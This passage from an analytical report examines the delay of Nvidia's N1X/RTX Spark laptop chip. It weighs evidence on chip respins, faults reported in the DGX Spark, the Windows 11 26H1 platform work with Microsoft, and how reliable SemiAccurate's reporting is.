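The quickest remedy is a firmware fix. Engineers can sometimes avoid a fault by changing the order of operations, adding a short wait or switching off the feature that causes it. For example, *Appendix B* of NVIDIA's Linux documentation gives a software workaround for T241-FABRIC-4, a hardware erratum in its Grace server processors. A firmware fix needs no factory time and works on chips already made, although it may reduce speed or battery life, or disable a feature. Writing and testing it can take weeks or months.

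If software cannot avoid the fault, the next option is to change the chip's wiring. Factories build the transistors first, then add many layers of metal on top to connect them. Designers usually scatter some spare transistors across the chip and can later fix a mistake by rewiring these spares. A change to the upper metal layers requires new masks only for those layers. The factory can also finish wafers that it stopped before that stage, which saves much of the usual production time. According to Tom's Hardware, small changes of this kind take weeks or months.

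The slowest option is to change the logic, which means moving or adding transistors or rearranging the lowest metal layers. The factory then needs many new masks and has to start with blank wafers. According to Tom's Hardware, this can take half a year or more, including a new tape-out, test wafers and repeating all the testing. Tom's Hardware gives an overall range of three to six months for a respin of a 4 nm chip.

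Heise expected a redesign of the display controller to take at least six months. It said several sources had told it, without knowing the exact cause, that the N1X was delayed by about that long. When reports of design problems in Nvidia's Blackwell data-center chips appeared in 2024, Nomad76 relayed an estimate of three months or more in *Design Issues May Postpone Launch of NVIDIA's Advanced Blackwell AI Chips*.

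### Would a respin fit the launch dates?

The table starts from 14 July 2025, when SemiAccurate reported the problem, and adds the later steps one after another. This assumes that the problem needed a respin and that work on it started that day.

| Step | Time allowed | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respin begins | Date of SemiAccurate's report | 14 July 2025 | 14 July 2025 |
| Corrected chip passes its tests | 3 or 6 months, from Tom's Hardware | Mid-October 2025 | Mid-January 2026 |
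| Volume production delivers chips | 5 months, from SemiAccurate | Mid-March 2026 | Mid-June 2026 |
| Laptops tested, built and shipped | 3 months, an assumption | Mid-June 2026 | Mid-September 2026 |

The announcement on 1 June 2026 fits both cases. Nvidia needed only a few machines to show, and PC makers could have built those from corrected samples without waiting for volume production. Sales began on 16 October, which also fits both cases, but this was one month after the date in the slow case and four months after the date in the fast one. If the respin went quickly, something else must account for the remaining time.

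Several of the assumptions are shaky:

- **The starting date.** Engineers may have known about the problem weeks before SemiAccurate did. It is also unclear whether they decided on a respin at all.
- **The length of the respin.** Tom's Hardware gave its estimate for a 4 nm chip, but the N1X uses a 3 nm process, which may take longer. Three months is also hard to reconcile with SemiAccurate's figure of about five months for TSMC to make 3 nm chips, since corrected test chips have to go through the same factory. It is plausible for a change in the upper metal layers, or if Nvidia paid for priority. For a change to the logic, six months is closer to the minimum.
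- **Production.** The five months are Demerjian's rough figure. The calculation assumes that they include joining the two dies in one package, which would otherwise add more time. Nvidia could have shortened this step by ordering wafers early.
- **Laptop testing.** PC makers could have done much of this during volume production, using early samples. With a complete overlap, the laptops would have been ready between mid-March and mid-June 2026, leaving at least four months to explain.

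The errors that SemiAccurate reported on 10 October 2025 fit the launch date more closely. On the same assumptions, a respin that started then would have put laptops on sale between 10 September and 10 December 2026, and the actual date is near the middle of that range. But the range covers a whole autumn, when PC makers would have wanted to launch anyway, so the calculation shows only that a respin was possible.

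### Evidence for and against new silicon

The strongest claim that the GB10 needed no respin comes from ServeTheHome, which reported from Hot Chips that the chip worked in its first version, A0. Heise covered the same conference and reported the opposite. NVIDIA's slides do not mention A0 or respins, so ServeTheHome's claim presumably came from the speaker, who had reason to present the project as a success.

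The two accounts partly agree. Heise had also described the GB10 as generally working, and a chip can run well in its first version even if its display controller is faulty. But the accounts conflict on whether Nvidia made new masks for the GB10. Both could be accurate only if the corrected version was meant for the N1X.

The DGX Spark that TechInsights took apart probably had the original display controller. According to TechInsights, the machine's CPU die, which holds the controller, carries an August 2024 date and the code "AHJ11488B". If MediaTek finished the layout then, five months of manufacturing would have produced the first chips around January 2025, when Nvidia first showed the GB10. Engineers would then have found the faults in early 2025, in time for SemiAccurate's first report. A die with a corrected layout should carry a later date.

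This is not conclusive, because MediaTek may have changed a few metal layers without updating the date. The final "B" could also stand for a second version, or it could be part of the product number. Even if it marks a second version, MediaTek would have finished that version months before anyone reported a fault.

The GPU die is less informative. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Floorplan Analysis* (2026) gives its marking as "T254G-A01", and *DGX Spark GB10*, a DGX Spark owner's post on Nvidia's developer forum, lists the graphics as "rev a1". A1 is a very common label on Nvidia's retail graphics chips, so it may not mean that this die was revised after an A0 version. A new version of the GPU die also would not have repaired a display controller on the other die.

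The finished DGX Spark does not seem to have had the fault heise described. In the forum thread *NV Re-Enter ARM PC market in Q1-2026?*, the user MS_AT quotes a ServeTheHome review whose testers got a garbled picture over HDMI when they set their LG screens to 1440p and also had trouble with very wide monitors. These complaints concern particular screens and settings, which would make little sense if the machine could produce only one resolution. These problems could be side effects of a workaround, but immature drivers would explain them equally well.

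Individual failures are even weaker evidence, because one defective machine would not reveal a flaw in the design. *No video output, no DRM devices detected, BIOS inaccessible* describes another owner's new DGX Spark, which started normally but never showed a picture. A broken display controller could cause that, but the owner also reported that a security setting was blocking the driver.

There seems to be no public erratum for the GB10's display controller or power supply. An erratum like the one for Nvidia's Grace processors would have been good evidence of a firmware fix. Its absence means little, because chip companies often share errata only with the manufacturers that use their chips.

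The evidence for the N1X itself is thinner and points the other way. Supply-chain reports in July 2025 mentioned revisions, and TrendForce's summary said Nvidia was assessing a new version, which does not show that it manufactured one. In early 2026 a leaker blamed "tons of bugs" for a further delay, but Notebookcheck's *Nvidia N1X ARM APU reportedly suffers from software issues* interpreted these as mostly software bugs.

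Most likely, the GB10 did have a display fault, and Nvidia got the first DGX Sparks working without new silicon. This matches the August 2024 date on the die, ServeTheHome's report and SemiAccurate's statement that Nvidia fixed the first problem without a respin. If so, either heise was wrong about the new masks or they were for the N1X. The date on the CPU die from an RTX Spark laptop could help show which. A date later than August 2024 would be strong evidence that MediaTek changed the silicon for the Windows version, and the same date would make a major redesign unlikely.

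### What Nvidia and MediaTek have said

Neither Nvidia nor MediaTek appears to have publicly answered the fault reports. According to heise, Huang told several audiences around Computex 2025 that the GB10 had worked at the first attempt and that mass production was about to start. In August, heise noted that Nvidia had not officially explained why the DGX Spark was late. When that computer went on sale, MediaTek (2025) described the GB10 as a joint design that drew on MediaTek's experience with power-efficient chips.

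Demerjian has repeatedly written that Nvidia publicly blamed Microsoft, and in October 2025 he wrote that it had also blamed MediaTek. He quotes no such statement in the free portions of his articles. Nvidia may instead have complained privately to PC makers, who then told him.

### How far SemiAccurate can be trusted

SemiAccurate clearly has sources close to the project. Demerjian wrote in *A few more details about Nvidia's N1 and N1X SoCs* (April 2025) that his site had reported Nvidia's laptop plans almost two years earlier, which would be some months before Reuters did. Heise's source later described a fault in the display controller, one of the two areas Demerjian named in 2026. Heise had read SemiAccurate's first reports, so its source may not have been fully independent, but the detail about a single resolution does not appear in SemiAccurate's freely available text.

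Demerjian is also openly hostile to Nvidia. In October 2025 he wrote of a "stink of death" around the chip and joked that the company might blame aliens. In his first article he blamed Nvidia partly because he believed it had wrongly blamed others before, including TSMC for problems with its Fermi graphics chips. That old grievance is weak evidence of what went wrong with a new chip. He states in his articles that he has no investments in the companies he covers, but he sells subscriptions, and dramatic problems help to sell them.

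His predictions about the product itself have been poor. By his own account, SemiAccurate called the chip "broken and unfixable", yet PC makers later sold laptops with it. On 10 October 2025 he dismissed the release of the DGX Spark as a publicity stunt involving fewer than 100 machines, but it went on sale to the public five days later. He also said that Nvidia would make the laptops and let PC makers put their names on them, but heise reported that laptop makers were designing their own motherboards. SemiAccurate's reports are therefore better evidence that engineers had found a problem, or that a date had moved, than evidence of how bad the problem was.

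## Why related silicon shipped in a Linux desktop a year earlier

Nvidia began selling the DGX Spark on 15 October 2025, a year and a day before the first RTX Spark laptops. The desktop's GB10 chip is so similar to the N1X that a fault serious enough to stop one from working should have stopped both. The extra year therefore probably comes from something only the laptops needed, unless the companies changed the silicon in between.

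### What Huang said about the two chips

At a joint press conference with Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, on 18 September 2025 (Intel, *Webcast Replay*, 2025), Huang said that the N1 would go into the DGX Spark. Nvidia and Intel had just agreed to develop PC chips together, and he was explaining that Nvidia's Arm plans would continue. He added that the chip would also go into "many other versions of products like that", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang confirms the upcoming N1 APU that's heading for*.

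PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware both took Huang's remark as confirmation that the chips were the same. In the passage they quote, he did not say "identical" or mention the N1X, Windows or laptops. A shared design is very likely, because Huang was in a position to know and the specifications later matched. But chip companies often keep one name through several revisions of the silicon, and his remark does not rule that out.

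### The DGX Spark's own delay

NVIDIA (2025) announced the computer on 6 January 2025 as Project DIGITS, to go on sale in May from $3,000. By its GTC conference in March, Nvidia had renamed it DGX Spark and apparently delayed it. NVIDIA's *GTC2025 Highlights* reprints an Engadget headline saying it would arrive "this summer". At Computex in May, Nvidia said the computer was a few weeks away.

In August, Nvidia told people who had reserved a DGX Spark that the first units would arrive "this fall", without explaining the delay. One of them speculated in *DGX Spark Release Updates?* that the silence might mean a hidden quality problem. Heise online reported that when someone at the Hot Chips conference that month asked when his pre-order would arrive, the audience was amused and Nvidia gave no date. It added that nobody had yet demonstrated a running DGX Spark in public.

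NVIDIA (2025) announced on 13 October that the DGX Spark would start shipping that week. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15* reported that the price had risen to $3,999. Seven other brands had their own versions. According to heise online's *Mini-PCs*, these shared one motherboard and differed only in case, cooling and storage. Nvidia therefore had to get only one board working, whereas each laptop maker had to design its own.

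Even at launch, heise had only rumors about the cause. According to those rumors, problems with the GB10, including trouble with different display resolutions, caused the five-month delay and an even longer one to the N1X.

The desktop's delay gives a rough idea of how much of the laptops' delay the shared faults can explain. If those faults delayed the DGX Spark by five months, they would have moved laptops planned for October 2025 to March 2026. The laptops went on sale seven months after that. Something specific to the laptops must account for the remaining time, although it could still be a chip fault that Nvidia could work around in a desktop but not in a laptop.

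### How the two products differ

The technical details in the table come mainly from NVIDIA's specifications for the DGX Spark and NVIDIA's for RTX Spark.

| | DGX Spark | RTX Spark laptops | Effect on the reported faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | DGX OS, Nvidia's version of Linux | Windows 11 | Linux hides missing Windows support and any chip fault that only Windows triggers |
| Power limit of the chip | 140 W | 45 to 80 W | The desktop is more likely to expose power faults at full load; the laptop, faults in saving power |
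| Battery and sleep | No battery; can stay awake all the time | Battery; must sleep and wake reliably | The desktop hides high idle power and many sleep faults |
| Built-in screen | None | OLED, 14 to 16 inches | The laptop exposes a display-controller fault immediately |
| External displays | One HDMI, up to three DisplayPort over USB-C | HDMI and DisplayPort, with G-Sync, which varies the refresh rate | Both expose a display fault, but only to people who attach a monitor |
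| Graphics drivers | Linux drivers, used mostly for AI | Windows drivers for games and creative programs | The desktop hides faults in Windows drivers and many that only games trigger |
| Buyers | AI developers | Creators, gamers and developers | Developers can live with workarounds that other buyers would not accept |
| Price | $3,999 at launch | Set by each PC maker | No direct effect |

The laptop's power limit may not be strict. Tom's Hardware's *Surface Laptop Ultra targets 110W TDP for RTX Spark Superchip* (2026) reported a 110 W target for Microsoft's machine, but Microsoft replied that this was not a sustained figure.

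RTX Spark desktops are an even better comparison because they run Windows but have no battery or built-in screen. Nvidia gives their chip the same 140 W limit as the GB10, and ServeTheHome found MSI's model nearly identical on the outside to MSI's GB10 machine. In August 2025, heise reported that all the DGX Spark partners hoped to offer Windows. The partners had a suitable board by October, but Nvidia did not announce a Windows desktop with this chip until June 2026.

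Missing Windows support could explain that gap, as could a chip fault that appeared only under Windows, but problems with laptop batteries, screens or motherboards cannot. Nvidia may also have held back a nearly finished desktop to launch it with the laptops, but it would then have lost months of sales to buyers who were already asking for one.

### Display output

According to NVIDIA's *DGX Spark User Guide* (2026), a November 2025 update made the DGX Spark work better with monitors and other accessories. A January 2026 update improved its handling of multiple monitors and of resolutions and refresh rates other than those a screen was built for.

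Software therefore reduced the trouble that early reviewers had with some resolutions, whether or not Nvidia had also corrected the silicon.

In March 2026 the guide still listed one display fault as a known issue. After long inactivity, an HDMI monitor might not wake when the user pressed a key, and Nvidia advised pressing a button on the monitor. A laptop's built-in screen has no such button, so Nvidia could not have sold a laptop whose screen had the same fault.

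Some owners had worse problems. One reported in *DGX Spark HDMI Display Stops Working Every* that the picture disappeared every day or two while the computer kept running, and later returned the machine. Another, in *HDMI port errors and abnormal monitor output*, tested two DGX Sparks with the same monitor and cable and got a faulty picture from only one, which suggests a defective unit more than a design flaw. The owner of an MSI version wrote in *USB-C DisplayPort ports (DFP-1 to DFP-4) not detected after boot unless monitor* that the computer ignored USB-C monitors at startup until someone reconnected the cable. Because reconnecting the cable fixed the problem, the cause was probably firmware or drivers.

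### Heat, power draw and stability

The best-known complaint came from John Carmack, a programmer of the game Doom. He wrote on 27 October 2025 that his DGX Spark drew at most 100 W of its rated 240 W, delivered about half the advertised performance and still got quite hot. He also mentioned a report of spontaneous restarts. Tom's Hardware quoted his post in *AMD swoops in to help as John Carmack slams Nvidia's $4,000 DGX*.

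NVIDIA explained in its *DGX Spark Power Clarification* that the 240 W figure covers the whole system, with 140 W for the chip and 100 W for the network adapter, storage and USB devices, and that its monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, shows only the GPU's share. According to Tom's Hardware, ServeTheHome measured just under 200 W with the CPU and GPU both busy, so the machine could draw much more than Carmack saw.

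Carmack's performance estimate is also uncertain. He started from Nvidia's figure of one petaflop, or 1,000 teraflops, and halved it three times, once for not skipping zeros and twice for moving from 4-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. That gave 125 teraflops, about twice what he measured. PC Gamer pointed out that this conversion may not hold, because Blackwell has dedicated circuits for 4-bit work. It also considered the heat a bad sign for a slim laptop, but said the desktop's very small case might be partly to blame. A laptop would also run the chip at a much lower power limit.

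Reports of sudden shutdowns are more relevant to the alleged faults in power delivery. *DGX Spark (GB10) reproducibly hard powers-off under GPU load* describes a machine that switched off completely whenever the GPU's power rose to about 82 W. Its owner suspected a protective cutoff, since a software crash would normally cause a freeze or a restart. In *GB10 is power limited after crash*, another owner's chip ran at under 10 W after a crash until the power supply was unplugged for a while.

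In October 2026, an owner whose machine kept resetting reported on the NVIDIA Developer Forums that it had run for ten days without a reset after they disabled the CPU's deep idle states, which save power when the processor is idle. A desktop can manage without these states, but a laptop needs them for acceptable battery life. One machine is not enough to show that the N1X had this fault, but the report shows how disabling idle states could mask such a fault on a desktop.

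These posts cannot show how common any problem was, because people whose machines work have little reason to write. In *DGX Spark is not suitable for professional workloads due to thermal instability*, a business owner who had run one DGX Spark unattended every night for about six months replied to the original complaint. The many reports suggest that some units had serious problems, but most would be hard to tell apart from a bad power supply, poor cooling or a software bug.

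Idle power would also have been a problem in a laptop. In *Dell's version of the DGX Spark fixes pain points*, Geerling found Dell's model fast enough for coding, browsing and media editing, but it drew about 30 W when idle. At that rate, an 80 watt-hour laptop battery would be empty in less than three hours. The desktop's ConnectX-7 network adapter may have accounted for much of this power draw, because Nvidia's January 2026 update saved up to 18 W by switching the adapter off when not in use. If Geerling's figure fell by the full 18 W, the same battery would last almost seven hours, not counting the screen. Nvidia promised "all-day battery life" for the laptops, so it still had to improve low-power operation.

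### SemiAccurate's claim that the release was for show

On 10 October 2025, SemiAccurate reported that Nvidia was lending reviewers fewer than 100 machines in total so it could claim to have met its shipping date. The site said the machines did not work properly, could not run Windows stably and had to be returned after 15 October.

The number of review units may be right, but it is weak evidence of how many were for sale. An American buyer with no reservation wrote in *DGX Spark Out of Stock* that he ordered a machine on 19 October and that it shipped soon afterward. Another customer reported limited stock at Micro Center, a chain of computer shops, during launch week. Supplies seem to have been tight, but this was a real public release, with sales beginning on 15 October.

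The claim about Windows is harder to judge because SemiAccurate described two different problems, writing both that none of the units would run Windows and that they could not run it stably. Windows would not have worked even on perfect silicon if Nvidia had not supplied the necessary drivers, but a chip fault would be a plausible cause if Windows kept crashing with suitable drivers. SemiAccurate did not specify in the free part of the article which problem its sources had seen. Owners' later experience supports the claim that some machines were faulty, but not that the chip was generally unusable.

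### Whether the laptops use revised silicon

The DGX Spark shows that by October 2025 the CPU, GPU, memory controller and the link between the dies worked together well enough to sell, and that TSMC could make them in at least modest numbers. It doesn't show whether the laptops' N1X is the same version of the chip.

Several owners in the discussion *DGX Spark vs RTX Spark* wrote that both products use the same GB10. Nvidia advertises a memory bandwidth of about 300 GB per second for RTX Spark and 273 for the DGX Spark, a difference participants attributed to rounding or faster memory chips. Heise's report from Hot Chips supports the second explanation. It listed the GB10 with LPDDR5X-9400 memory, while the DGX Spark went on sale with the slower LPDDR5X-8533, so the GB10 was apparently designed for the higher speed from the start.

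Another participant relayed a reviewer's suggestion that RTX Spark must be a different chip because it has a neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit for running AI tasks at low power. The NPU would be better evidence if the GB10 lacked one, but the GB10 may contain an NPU that the first product built around it does not use.

Owners also noticed that a firmware update had added a certificate for starting Windows securely on the DGX Spark. Nvidia may therefore be preparing to support Windows on the older machines, although Windows would also need drivers. If Windows eventually runs reliably on a DGX Spark from 2025, the original silicon probably did not cause the laptops' additional year of delay.

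## What Windows needed before the chip could ship

Nvidia could sell the DGX Spark in 2025 without waiting for Microsoft because that computer runs a version of Linux that Nvidia supplies. The laptops needed Windows, and only Microsoft can change the core of Windows. Supply-chain sources blamed Microsoft for part of the delay, and SemiAccurate reported that Nvidia did too. That explanation fits the known dates fairly well for 2025 but poorly for most of 2026.

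### What an operating system needs for a new chip

When a PC starts, its firmware runs first. It sets up the memory, loads Windows and passes it tables that describe the hardware, including the cores, their power-saving states and the connected devices. The chip company and the PC maker have to prepare this firmware for each new design. If a table is wrong, Windows may crash before it can display anything.

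Windows has to divide work among the N1X's fast and power-saving cores. A game may stutter if its main task lands on a slow core, while checking email on a fast core wastes battery. Peter Dawoud, a Microsoft product manager, told Tom's Guide that earlier Arm processors running Windows did not arrange their cores as Nvidia does (*I spoke to the Microsoft PM rebuilding Windows 11*). Microsoft responded with a feature called workload profile scheduling, which adjusts how Windows uses the cores to suit the task.

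It is unclear how much work this took. Windows Latest's *Microsoft optimized Windows 11 with Workload Profile Scheduling* (2026) described it as a rewrite of fundamental parts of the scheduler. Microsoft wrote only that it had implemented the feature and optimized it for RTX Spark. Tom's Guide reported that Windows 11 could adapt to the new layout without a kernel rewrite.

Power management also involves the PC makers. Many install their own programs for controlling fans and performance, which can conflict with the settings in Windows. On RTX Spark machines, Windows controls fans and performance through a common framework, so each maker had to fit its tuning into Microsoft's framework. Dawoud said that users who choose the best performance in Windows now get the tuning that the laptop's maker intended.

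Nvidia had decades of experience with graphics drivers but no finished driver it could reuse unchanged. Its Windows drivers were for x86 processors, and Prism cannot emulate the parts that run in the kernel. Its drivers for the DGX Spark ran on Arm, but under Linux. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark Gets First Developer Drivers*, reported the first preview of a native Windows on Arm driver on 19 July 2026, about three months before the laptops went on sale.

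The shared memory required changes too. Windows allocates memory in blocks called pages. CPUs work well with small pages of 4 KB, whereas GPUs work better with pages of up to 2 MB. The computer has to keep track of every page, and a 60 GB AI model fills almost 15 million small pages but fewer than 30,000 large ones. According to Tom's Guide, Microsoft changed the memory manager so that the CPU and GPU can use different page sizes at the same time.

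### Emulation and Arm versions of programs

Windows on Arm could already run most x86 programs, but games were a weak point. PC Gamer's *The reason Nvidia's upcoming Arm CPU is delayed*, which covered the DigiTimes report in July 2025, noted that Arm had called Windows compatibility largely solved. PC Gamer was unconvinced after its own tests earlier that year, particularly about games.

One problem was AVX and AVX2, x86 instructions that process several numbers at once. Modern games increasingly rely on them. Microsoft added support for both to Prism in 2025, according to its *Windows PC gaming in 2025* (2025). This helped all Windows on Arm computers, nearly all of which used Qualcomm processors.

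Another problem was stuttering. Prism translates a game's instructions on the same CPU the game needs, so some frames can arrive late even if the average frame rate is high. For RTX Spark, Microsoft changed how Prism assigns work to the CPU. The journalist from Tom's Guide found the frame rates much steadier than on earlier versions, but gave no measurements.

Programs built for Arm avoid this translation. By June 2026, Blender, DaVinci Resolve, Photoshop and Premiere all had Arm versions, according to Microsoft. In August, Windows Central's *Microsoft celebrates major progress with Windows 11 on Arm PCs* put the number of supported apps at more than 7,000. A supported app is not necessarily built for Arm. The mathematics program MATLAB, for example, officially supports Windows on Arm but runs through Prism.

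### Anti-cheat software and games

Many online games won't start without anti-cheat software, which looks for programs that give a player an unfair advantage. This software often runs partly in the kernel, where Prism does not work. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says RTX Spark chip will support all major anti-cheat and DRM* describes the solution Nvidia presented in June 2026, in which the anti-cheat developer builds an Arm version of its software while the game itself still runs through Prism. A studio can therefore support the laptops without rebuilding its whole game.

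Much of the work to bring anti-cheat support to Windows on Arm came before RTX Spark, although Tom's Hardware suggested that only Nvidia had enough influence to make it happen and that Qualcomm's laptops had not been popular enough. In December 2025, Microsoft wrote that Easy Anti-Cheat, one of the most widely used systems, had gained Windows on Arm support through work by Epic, Qualcomm and Microsoft. It joined BattlEye, Denuvo and XIGNCODE3.

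Nvidia's launch brought in more publishers. On 31 May 2026, Microsoft announced that Riot Games would bring League of Legends and Valorant to the platform, and that PUBG: Battlegrounds would follow. In August, *RTX Spark laptops will launch with support for EA's Javelin Anticheat* (Andreadis, 2026) reported that Battlefield 6 and EA Sports FC 26 would work from the first day. Andreadis also reported support for more games in *ARC Raiders, THE FINALS, and Ubisoft game support confirmed for RTX Spark*.

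At Computex, Huang walked on stage with two PCs running recent games and said that RTX Spark would handle "every application that Windows has ever run", according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Now Has a Laptop Chip*. That cannot be literally true, because Prism does not support 16-bit programs from the early 1990s or anything that needs an x86 kernel driver.

At least one prominent game series, Call of Duty, was also unsupported when the laptops went on sale, even though Microsoft, a close partner of Nvidia, owns its publisher. *Spielen auf RTX Spark* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the series will not support RTX Spark until 2027. The likely obstacle is its anti-cheat software, which uses a kernel driver.

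In its launch post, copied in the forum thread *NVIDIA RTX Spark Windows 11 laptops launch on Friday, Oct. 16*, Nvidia promised support for "hundreds of top games". This was narrower than Huang's promise at Computex, though other games may well run through Prism. Some creative software was also unfinished. Photoshop and Premiere already ran on Arm, but the versions that Nvidia said would be up to twice as fast were still "coming soon". An improvement to Blender's preview images was due in November.

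Nvidia was evidently willing to launch with gaps in its software, so the missing games alone probably did not delay the launch. But Nvidia could hardly have launched without a stable version of Windows or working graphics drivers.

### Windows 11 26H1 and Bromine

Microsoft usually releases one major version of Windows 11 a year, in the second half. The name gives the year and the half, so 25H2 came out in the second half of 2025. Some versions share the same core, as 24H2 and 25H2 do. Both are built on a Windows platform release codenamed Germanium, and they differ mostly in features.

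The core of Windows, or platform, includes the kernel, the scheduler, power management and the rules drivers must follow, as Windows Latest's *Hands-on with Windows 11 26H1* explains. A new chip may need changes to several of these. Microsoft can make some of those changes to an existing platform through updates, but deeper changes are safer in a new one because a mistake in the old platform could affect hundreds of millions of PCs.

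Qualcomm's Snapdragon X chips had already needed a new Windows platform, Germanium, which underlies version 24H2. Microsoft therefore shipped 24H2 first on Snapdragon X laptops, which went on sale in June 2024. Other PCs did not receive it until October.

In November 2025, Microsoft released the first test build of another unusual Windows version, 26H1. It said the release contained only "platform changes to support specific silicon", but didn't name the silicon. Windows Central's *Microsoft confirms Windows 11 version 26H1, but it's not what you think* reported that the new platform was codenamed Bromine and that the test build, 28000, was believed to be its finished base. The site inferred that 26H1 was for the N1X and Qualcomm's next chip, the Snapdragon X2.

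Windows Central's later guide, *Windows 11 version 26H1*, said more definitely that both chips needed changes missing from 25H2 and that Microsoft was putting the work for both into Bromine. It names no source for this. Windows Central has a good record on Microsoft's internal plans, but Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft confirms Windows 11 26H1 will be for Arm devices only* still described the connection to the N1X as based on leaks and educated guesses.

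Microsoft released Windows 11 26H1 on 10 February 2026. In *What to know about Windows 11, version 26H1* (2026), a post on Microsoft's blog for IT departments, AriaUpdated wrote that "at this time" PCs with Snapdragon X2 processors would come with the new version. Microsoft's list of supported processors had three chips, all from the Snapdragon X2 family, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft details Windows 11 26H1 support cycle* (2026).

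The N1X's absence from the list means little, because Nvidia had not yet announced the chip and Microsoft was unlikely to announce it first. Microsoft's other wording allowed for more chips. Foley (2026) noted in *Windows 11 26H1* that the version was also for unspecified "select new silicon". One Microsoft support page, *Windows 11, version 26H1* (2026), mentioned only devices due in the first quarter of 2026, but another, *Windows 11, version 26H1 update history*, referred to devices arriving from early 2026 onward.

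### The version on RTX Spark laptops

RTX Spark laptops run Windows 11, but Microsoft's announcement does not give the version number. The company's page for the Surface Laptop Ultra lists only the edition of Windows 11, which depends on the configuration.

The Windows release that the N1X needed was most likely 26H1. The main alternative is 26H2, the regular update that Foley expected in about October 2026, the month the laptops went on sale. But 26H2 still uses the older Germanium platform. If Windows Central was right that the N1X needs Bromine, Microsoft could have used 26H2 only by adding the necessary changes to Germanium.

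A minor software update is further evidence of this. Microsoft's *KB5089174* describes a new version of an Nvidia component for 26H1 that helps AI programs use Nvidia graphics processors. Snapdragon X2 laptops have Qualcomm graphics, so they would not need it. The component's version number contains "2604", which may stand for April 2026, before Nvidia announced RTX Spark. This is not proof, because Microsoft may prepare such components for every version of Windows, and enthusiasts can install 26H1 on other PCs.

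Owners can check in the Windows settings whether their PC runs Bromine, whose build numbers begin with 28, or Germanium, whose build numbers begin with 26. The platform also affects future updates, because PCs with 26H1 cannot move to 26H2 and have to wait for a later release, probably 27H2. Microsoft will support 26H1 on Home and Pro PCs until March 2028.

### Qualcomm's reported exclusivity

A reported contract between Microsoft and Qualcomm could also have kept Nvidia out of the market. In October 2023, Reuters reported that Nvidia was designing a PC chip and cited two people who said Microsoft had given Qualcomm exclusive rights to develop chips for Windows on Arm until 2024. The terms are not public, so the exact end date is uncertain.

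If the report was right, the agreement helps explain why Nvidia could not have sold the N1X before 2025, but not why the laptops took until October 2026. Qualcomm had the Windows on Arm market to itself long after the reported deal ended. In June 2026, heise online wrote that Qualcomm's Snapdragon X chips would finally have competition.

The exclusivity arrangement may have contributed indirectly to the delay. For years, Microsoft had developed Windows on Arm almost entirely around Qualcomm's processors, and Dawoud's comment about the unfamiliar core layout suggests that this left more of Windows to adapt for the N1X. But exclusivity would not necessarily have stopped Nvidia and Microsoft from preparing before it ended.

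### Whether Microsoft caused the delay

Demerjian first reported Nvidia's complaints about Microsoft in April 2025, and TipRanks' *Nvidia has serious issue with upcoming chip, SemiAccurate reports* repeated them for investors without adding a source. A week later, Demerjian (2025) called the complaints false in *More Woes For That Upcoming Nvidia Chip*, but by October he was referring to a delay that Microsoft had forced.

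These statements can both be true. Microsoft cannot have caused a fault in Nvidia's silicon, so Demerjian may have been right to reject that excuse, but Windows could still have been late for separate reasons.

DigiTimes' sources blamed Windows in July 2025, along with chip revisions and weak demand. In January 2026 the newspaper again attributed the delay past late 2025 to Microsoft's timing, according to Windows Latest's *Nvidia prepares multiple Arm-based chips for 2026 and 2027* (2026). The second report does not independently confirm the first, but Microsoft's later actions support both. Commercial Times' version of the July story had put the new Windows release several quarters away, and 26H1 came out almost seven months later. The sources evidently knew something about Microsoft's schedule before it was public, although the phrase "next-generation operating system" overstated the change,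 since 26H1 had the same features as 25H2.

The table adds the joint work that Tom's Guide described. The first date is an estimate, made by counting back eight months from the end of 2025.

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About April or May 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia engineers begin eight months of close joint work | Tom's Guide |
| November 2025 | Microsoft finishes the base of Bromine | Windows Central |
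| About the end of 2025 | The first RTX Spark machine starts up | Tom's Guide |
| 10 February 2026 | Microsoft releases 26H1 for Snapdragon X2 PCs | AriaUpdated |
| 31 May 2026 | Microsoft describes its Windows changes for RTX Spark | Microsoft |
| 19 July 2026 | Press reports the first preview of Nvidia's Windows on Arm driver | Mujtaba |

If the N1X needed Bromine, PC makers could not have sold finished laptops in the fall of 2025, even if the chip had been ready. Microsoft therefore probably shares responsibility for the missed 2025 date. Bromine is harder to blame for the later delay, because Snapdragon X2 PCs were using the new platform in early 2026, about eight months before the first RTX Spark laptops went on sale.

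Nvidia's defenders could reasonably argue that a platform ready for Qualcomm was not necessarily ready for the N1X. Microsoft seems to have still been working on the memory changes at the end of May 2026, when it wrote that it was "enhancing" the handling of page sizes. Nvidia also had to produce a new graphics driver for a much larger GPU, while Qualcomm had years of Windows on Arm drivers to build on. But the graphics driver was mainly Nvidia's job, so by this argument Nvidia shares some of the responsibility with Microsoft.

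The July driver preview does not show how late that work was. Nvidia must have had usable drivers by June, when Huang showed games, and it had little reason to release drivers publicly before it announced the chip.

Tom's Guide puts the first start-up around the end of 2025, but that timing is in the journalist's words, not Dawoud's. Some version of the chip was already running by July 2025, when PC Gamer noted that N1X test results had been circulating for some time. Tom's Guide may have meant the first complete laptop, or the first machine with the new version of Windows. The start-up would be the most useful date if it were more precise, because a machine that first ran Windows in December could not have been in shops that fall, and DigiTimes' forecast of sales in the first quarter of 2026 would have been unrealistic.

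SemiAccurate claimed that none of the GB10 machines sent to reviewers in October 2025 would run Windows. If Microsoft and Nvidia were at that point still two or three months from starting Windows on their own RTX Spark machine, the reviewers' inability to run it was not a sign that the chip was broken.

Faulty silicon could equally have made the software work take longer. When Windows crashes on a new chip, engineers have to work out whether the cause is the operating system, a driver or the chip itself, and a workaround for a chip fault often ends up in the firmware or the driver. Eight months is a long time to get a first machine running on a sound chip, but not obviously too long for a new platform with a new driver. Microsoft and Nvidia have not published the internal bug reports that would show how much of that time went into each problem.

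## PC makers' plans, laptop demand and price

PC makers were already designing laptops around the N1X while Nvidia was still working on the chip and Microsoft on Windows. Early reports named Dell, Lenovo, ASUS and HP. In July 2025, supply-chain sources gave weak demand as one reason for the delay. The market was harder still when the laptops went on sale, with memory so expensive that prices started at about $2,600.

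### What a late chip costs a PC maker

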